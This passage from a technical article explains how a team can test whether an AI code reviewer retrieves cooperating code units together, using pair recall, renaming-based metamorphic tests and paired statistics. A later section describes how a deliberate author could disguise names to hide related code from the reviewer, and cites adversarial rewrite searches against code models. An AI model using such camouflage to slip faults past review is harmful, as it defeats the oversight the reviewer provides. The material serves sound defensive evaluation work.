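The code-completion study by Li and colleagues is closer to the problem because it retrieves code from other files. With all ten retrieved chunks in the prompt, a small model, StarCoderBase-3B, completed 47.3% of the tasks exactly. Leaving out the harmful chunks raised this to 50.0%, while leaving out the neutral ones, which made up most of the total, left it almost unchanged at 47.0%.

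Those labels depend on knowing the correct completion, so a working tool can't use them directly. Li and colleagues therefore trained CodeFilter to predict which chunks would help. It improved exact matches by about 3% on average and cut the retrieved part of the prompt by more than 80%. Training a similar filter for review would require known faults paired with the code needed to notice them, and such pairs are much harder to collect than missing lines of code.

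If the result for neutral chunks in code completion also holds for review, an irrelevant structural neighbour usually wastes space without making the model's answer worse. Leaving out the cleanup job, however, can make the fault impossible to confirm. It therefore seems worth reserving a few places in the prompt for structural neighbours, even if most turn out to hold nothing useful. Filling the prompt with every neighbour in the graph would need much better evidence.

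## How can a team measure whether its reviewer sees cooperating code together?

A team can collect pairs of code units known to work together, run its reviewer, and count how many pairs appear together in a prompt. It can then remove the comments and meaningful names from a copy of the repository and count again. The first count shows how many pairs the reviewer misses in ordinary code, and the drop shows how much it depends on comments and names. Researchers have worked out most parts of this test while studying how rewriting programs affects code models.

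### Collecting pairs that work together

The easiest pairs to collect are calls that a static analyser has resolved. A large repository has thousands of them, so a random sample is enough. The team should limit how many pairs include the same unit, or a logging function with 2,000 callers could fill much of the sample.

Run-time traces add links that static analysis misses. The team runs its tests, or a test copy of the service, and records which functions call each other and which read or write each stored value. For the toy pair, a wrapper around `store` could log every access. The log would show that `save_retention` writes `retention_days` and `nightly_cleanup` reads it, even if the two run hours apart. However, traces cover only the code that ran.

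Past faults that spanned two units are rarer, but they are closest to what the reviewer should catch. A person should check that understanding each fault required both units, because developers sometimes change two units together just to make the same fix in each.

The source of the pairs can favour one retriever over another. A graph-based retriever will do very well on pairs taken from its own call graph, so traces and past faults test it more fairly. In tests on past faults, a tool that uses the history of joint changes may already have the fix in its data, so the team should index the repository and its history as they stood before the fix.

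### What counts as finding a pair

Pair recall counts a pair if at least one prompt contains both units, so the team has to decide which prompts to include. A simple choice is to make a trivial change to each unit in turn and run the reviewer on each change. Reporting the two directions separately is also useful, since one can succeed when the other fails.

The team should check the final prompt, since a tool may cut the retriever's list to fit the context limit. A unit should count as seen only if the prompt includes the lines that link it to the code it cooperates with.

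If the reviewer is an agent that can pass work to other agents, the team needs to log the prompts of every agent. In *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code passed some of its exploration to a second agent, and the logs recorded all of that agent's searches and reading as a single step. If the second agent read the cleanup job and returned only a summary, the main agent would never have both functions in its prompt.

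### Why the same pairs can test rewritten code

The second half of the test is based on metamorphic testing, which checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. This is useful when nobody knows the correct output for a single input. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) gives the sine function as an example. A tester may not know the sine of 1.2, but sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*, so the program should return the same value for 1.2 and π − 1.2. If it doesn't, at least one answer is wrong.

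Two units that work together before a semantics-preserving rewrite still work together afterwards, so the equivalent rule for a reviewer is that if they shared a prompt before the rewrite, they should share one after it. The team can reuse its list of pairs without labelling the rewritten code. A retriever that misses a pair both times also satisfies this rule, so the team needs to report pair recall for each version as well as the change between them.

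Four versions of the repository separate the main effects.

| Version | Comments | Names in the pair | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Original | Original |
| No comments | Removed everywhere | Original | Original |
| Neutral everywhere | Removed everywhere | Placeholders | Placeholders |
| Neutral pair | Removed only in the pair | Placeholders | Original |

The last version matches SACL's one-sided setting, which removed names from the correct answer but not from its competitors. It needs a separate copy for each pair, but the tool only has to recompute vectors for the two units and any code that mentions their new names. To save time, the team could rename 20 pairs at once from different parts of the repository, since changing 40 units among 10,000 would barely affect the competitors.

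A name that appears in many functions should get the same placeholder in all of them. Suppose 3,000 unrelated functions use the name `value`. If each function gets a different placeholder for it, one common word becomes 3,000 rare ones, and keyword search may start to find pairs that it used to miss. If the tool includes file paths in the text it embeds, the team can test neutral file and folder names in the same way.

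### Checking that the rewritten program still works

Researchers have studied renaming much more than comments or code search. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found 121 different rewrites. About 87% of the studies renamed identifiers, while only 6% or 9% edited comments (the review gives both figures) and 6.5% tested code search. Few studies reported confidence intervals or tested for statistical significance. Asgari and colleagues want future studies to report how often rewritten code compiles and to share automatic validity checkers.

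A published rewrite may change what code does even when it is described as preserving behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, applied 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving rewrites from four earlier publications to C and C++ functions and checked up to 20 results of each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 changed the code's behaviour.

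Language models can write tools that rewrite code, but these tools need checking too. Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-SPT*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose new kinds of rewrite and then write tools to apply them. These tools can rewrite any amount of code without further calls to the model. The researchers ran each tool on 1,000 Python programs and used unit tests to count how many it changed without breaking them.

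An earlier hand-written tool successfully renamed variables in 989 programs, and the generated tool did so in 760. Across 20 newly invented kinds of rewrite, the number of successes ranged from 11 to 840. These figures don't distinguish programs that a tool broke from programs it left unchanged. But the hand-written tool could rename something in nearly every program, so the generated one must have broken or skipped more than 200 that it could have renamed. An established refactoring tool looks like the better choice for plain renaming.

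Several checks can catch a bad rewrite. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) describes a method that checks that each renamed identifier still refers to the same thing, then parses the new code again. For complete programs, the method also compiles both versions, runs them on the same inputs, and compares their exit status, output and written files. The rule in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) rejects a generated rewrite if a result changes on any validation program.

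Testing one kind of rewrite at a time also makes the cause of a failure obvious. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested 14 rewrites this way on three Python projects that have about 43,000 tests between them. They found that no rewrite changed the outcome of any test, but point out that this doesn't prove the programs are equivalent, because tests cover only some of a program's behaviour.

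That limit is especially important for cooperating units. Suppose a renaming tool changes `retention_days` in the settings form but misses it in the cleanup job. If the tests only cover the two functions separately, they could all still pass even though the functions no longer work together. The team should rerun its traces on the rewritten code and exclude any pair that is no longer linked.

### Renaming across a whole project

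Renaming across a project is much harder than renaming inside one function, because every use, import and overriding method must change too. Drăgoi built a tool that does this for Java projects, using the code analysis in IntelliJ, a widely used editor. The tool renamed about 900 identifiers per task.

The tool had to leave many other names alone, including those of classes mentioned in non-Java files, classes that an outside framework manages, getters and setters, and standard methods such as `toString`. It also skipped public methods that nothing in the project calls, because outside programs may use them. When a new name clashed with an existing one, the tool tried another suggestion, and it failed to rename a few percent of identifiers.

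Some names in the toy pair may also be unsafe to change. A web page sends the field `days`, a scheduler's configuration file might contain `nightly_cleanup`, and a live database may already hold values under `retention_days`. Renaming that last key could lose every customer's setting, yet tests that start with an empty database would still pass. Names left unchanged can make the reviewer look less dependent on wording than it is, so the team should report what share of names it changed.

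Drăgoi also had to apply the same renaming to tests that arrived later as a separate patch. The tool chose and saved the new names in one pass, then applied them in a second pass to the code with the new tests included. A team needs a similar record of names to recognise `save_retention` in a prompt after it has been renamed `func_17`.

To limit the work, Drăgoi renamed only the files involved in the known fix and files up to two steps away. An agent that searched further would still see original names. A team that renames only part of its repository would have the same problem, and its result would fall between the "neutral everywhere" and "neutral pair" versions.

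### An invented example with 400 pairs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests 400 pairs. On the original code, 328 pairs share a prompt, so pair recall is 0.82. On the "neutral pair" version, only 184 do, so pair recall is 0.46.

The approximate 95% interval for a recall of *p* from *n* independent pairs is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.82 ± 0.04 before renaming and 0.46 ± 0.05 after it. A breakdown by link type would show which types account for the drop.

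| Type of link | Pairs | Original | Neutral pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct call | 160 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Longer chain of calls | 80 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Shared data in memory | 120 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Database or configuration | 40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row's interval is about ±0.14, so 40 pairs give only a rough estimate. A team that cares about those links needs to sample more of them. It should also run the same pairs through the embedding, keyword and structural searches separately, because a good hybrid result can hide a search method that contributes nothing.

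The two versions contain the same pairs, so a paired test is the right way to compare them. Suppose 156 pairs shared a prompt only before renaming, 12 only afterwards, and the other 232 had the same result both times. McNemar's test measures how likely the 168 changed pairs would be to split this unevenly by chance. If renaming made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 84 in each direction, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The 156 pairs that shared a prompt only before renaming are 11 standard deviations above that. Pair recall drops by 0.36, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.41.

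Pairing is more useful when the difference is small. Suppose a new embedding model lowers pair recall from 0.82 to 0.79. With two separate samples of 400 pairs, a difference that size could easily arise by chance. But if both models were tested on the same 400 pairs, and the new one missed 14 that the old one found and found only 2 that the old one missed, an exact paired test gives a probability of about 0.4% that a split at least that uneven would arise by chance.

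These calculations assume independent pairs, which is often too optimistic. If many pairs come from the same module or share a unit, one naming habit can affect them all. With groups of five pairs and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 400 pairs give about as much information as 182 independent ones, and the interval around 0.46 widens from ±0.05 to ±0.07. The team can allow for this by resampling whole modules when it calculates the interval.

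A perfect score leaves some uncertainty too. A reviewer with a true miss rate of *m* has a (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ chance of missing nothing in 300 independent trials. That chance is 5% when *m* is about 1%, so 300 successes are still compatible with a 1% miss rate, which would mean about 200 missed pairs in a repository with 20,000 such links.

### Extra noise from agents

A fixed index usually returns the same list each time, but an agent may search differently on every run. In Drăgoi's tests, renaming and restructuring code did not significantly change the average success rate of either Claude Code or Codex. The largest change was 2.6 percentage points, while the average standard deviation between repeated runs of the same task was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Testing 25 tasks took more than 570 hours of computing time and cost about $1,200.

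Drăgoi suggests testing parts of an agent separately, such as how it explores a repository. Pair recall does this without requiring the agent to solve the whole task.

Running the agent twice on the unchanged code shows how many pairs appear or disappear by chance. After that, the team should generally spend its budget on more pairs instead of more runs of the same ones. Mahmud and colleagues derive the reason for randomly rewritten repositories, and it also holds for randomly chosen pairs. With *R* runs in total and *K* runs per pair, the variance of the average is

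$$\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R},$$

where σ² measures how much pairs differ from each other and ν how much the result for one pair varies between runs. If σ² is 0.15 and ν is 0.10, running 400 pairs once gives an interval of about 0.05 either side. Running 100 pairs four times costs the same and gives about 0.08.

### Why the average doesn't limit a deliberate author

Neutral rewrites measure how much a reviewer depends on wording in general, but an author trying to hide related code can choose both the pair and the rewrite. If removing names hid 5 pairs out of 100 and didn't affect the rest, pair recall would drop by only five points, but an author who wanted to hide one of those five pairs would succeed.

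Losses in real tests can be just as uneven. Mahmud and colleagues measured how often coding agents fixed reported issues before and after random rewrites. In the worst of their 16 set-ups, the success rate fell by 6.7 points on average, and three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. They describe their results as lower bounds on the possible harm, because someone who adjusted the rewrites after seeing the results could do more damage.

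Hooda and colleagues used this kind of feedback to test models that judge whether two programs do the same thing. They searched for combinations of rewrites that made a program seem as different as possible from its original. On their distance scale, 0 means the model is sure the programs match and 1 means it is sure they don't. For a model based on EmbeddingGemma, the average distance rose from 0.29 with earlier hand-written rewrites to 0.80 with 20 generated ones. For a model based on Snowflake's Arctic Embed, it rose from 0.07 to 0.93.

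Both searches tested the same models, so how robust the models appeared depended heavily on which rewrites the researchers had available. Even the higher figures are only the worst cases this search found. Those rewrites restructured code far more than semantic camouflage does, and the search had access to the model's score at every step, so the figures don't predict how well disguised names would work against a reviewer.

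A team can get a firmer guarantee from links that don't depend on names. Suppose a graph search has its own reserved places, uses no names in searching or ranking, and brings together 60% of the pairs. Consistent renaming then can't lower pair recall below 60%, provided that the graph tool handles the new names correctly, which the neutral versions test. Exact-name search offers no such guarantee because it works well only while the shared name is rare.

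### Keeping a record of what the reviewer missed

Pair recall describes the reviewer's average performance, but a team also needs to know what a particular review left out. A coverage record lists every known link of each changed unit and whether any prompt contained both ends. For a pull request that changes the settings form, it might look like this:

| Changed unit | Linked unit | Source of the link | Shared a prompt? | Next step |
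|---|---|---|---|---|
| `save_retention` | `settings_page` | Resolved call | Yes | None |
| `save_retention` | `nightly_cleanup` | Trace of `retention_days` | No | Second review with both functions |
| `save_retention` | Unknown | Call that the analyser couldn't resolve | Unknown | A person checks |

The tool should fill in the fourth column from logged prompts, because a model's account of what it read may be wrong. This only requires comparing two lists, with no extra calls to the model.

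The missed links then go to a second review, which puts each changed unit and its missing partners in the same prompt. Suppose a pull request changes three units with 12 known links each, and the first review covers five links for each unit. That leaves seven links per unit. If a prompt has room for one changed unit and seven partners, three extra prompts will cover all 21 remaining links.

A function with 2,000 callers would need 286 such prompts. The team could review a sample of the callers, give the riskiest ones to a person, and mark the rest as unreviewed. Whoever approves the change can then see how many callers nobody has checked.

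The record can include only links the team knows about, so there may be unlisted links even when every answer is "yes". When someone later finds a fault that crosses an unlisted link, the team should add that pair to its test set and look for a way to detect similar links. Over many pull requests, the share of "yes" answers from the first review gives a running estimate of pair recall on known links. A sudden fall in that share after a change of embedding model or context budget is a good reason to run the full test again.
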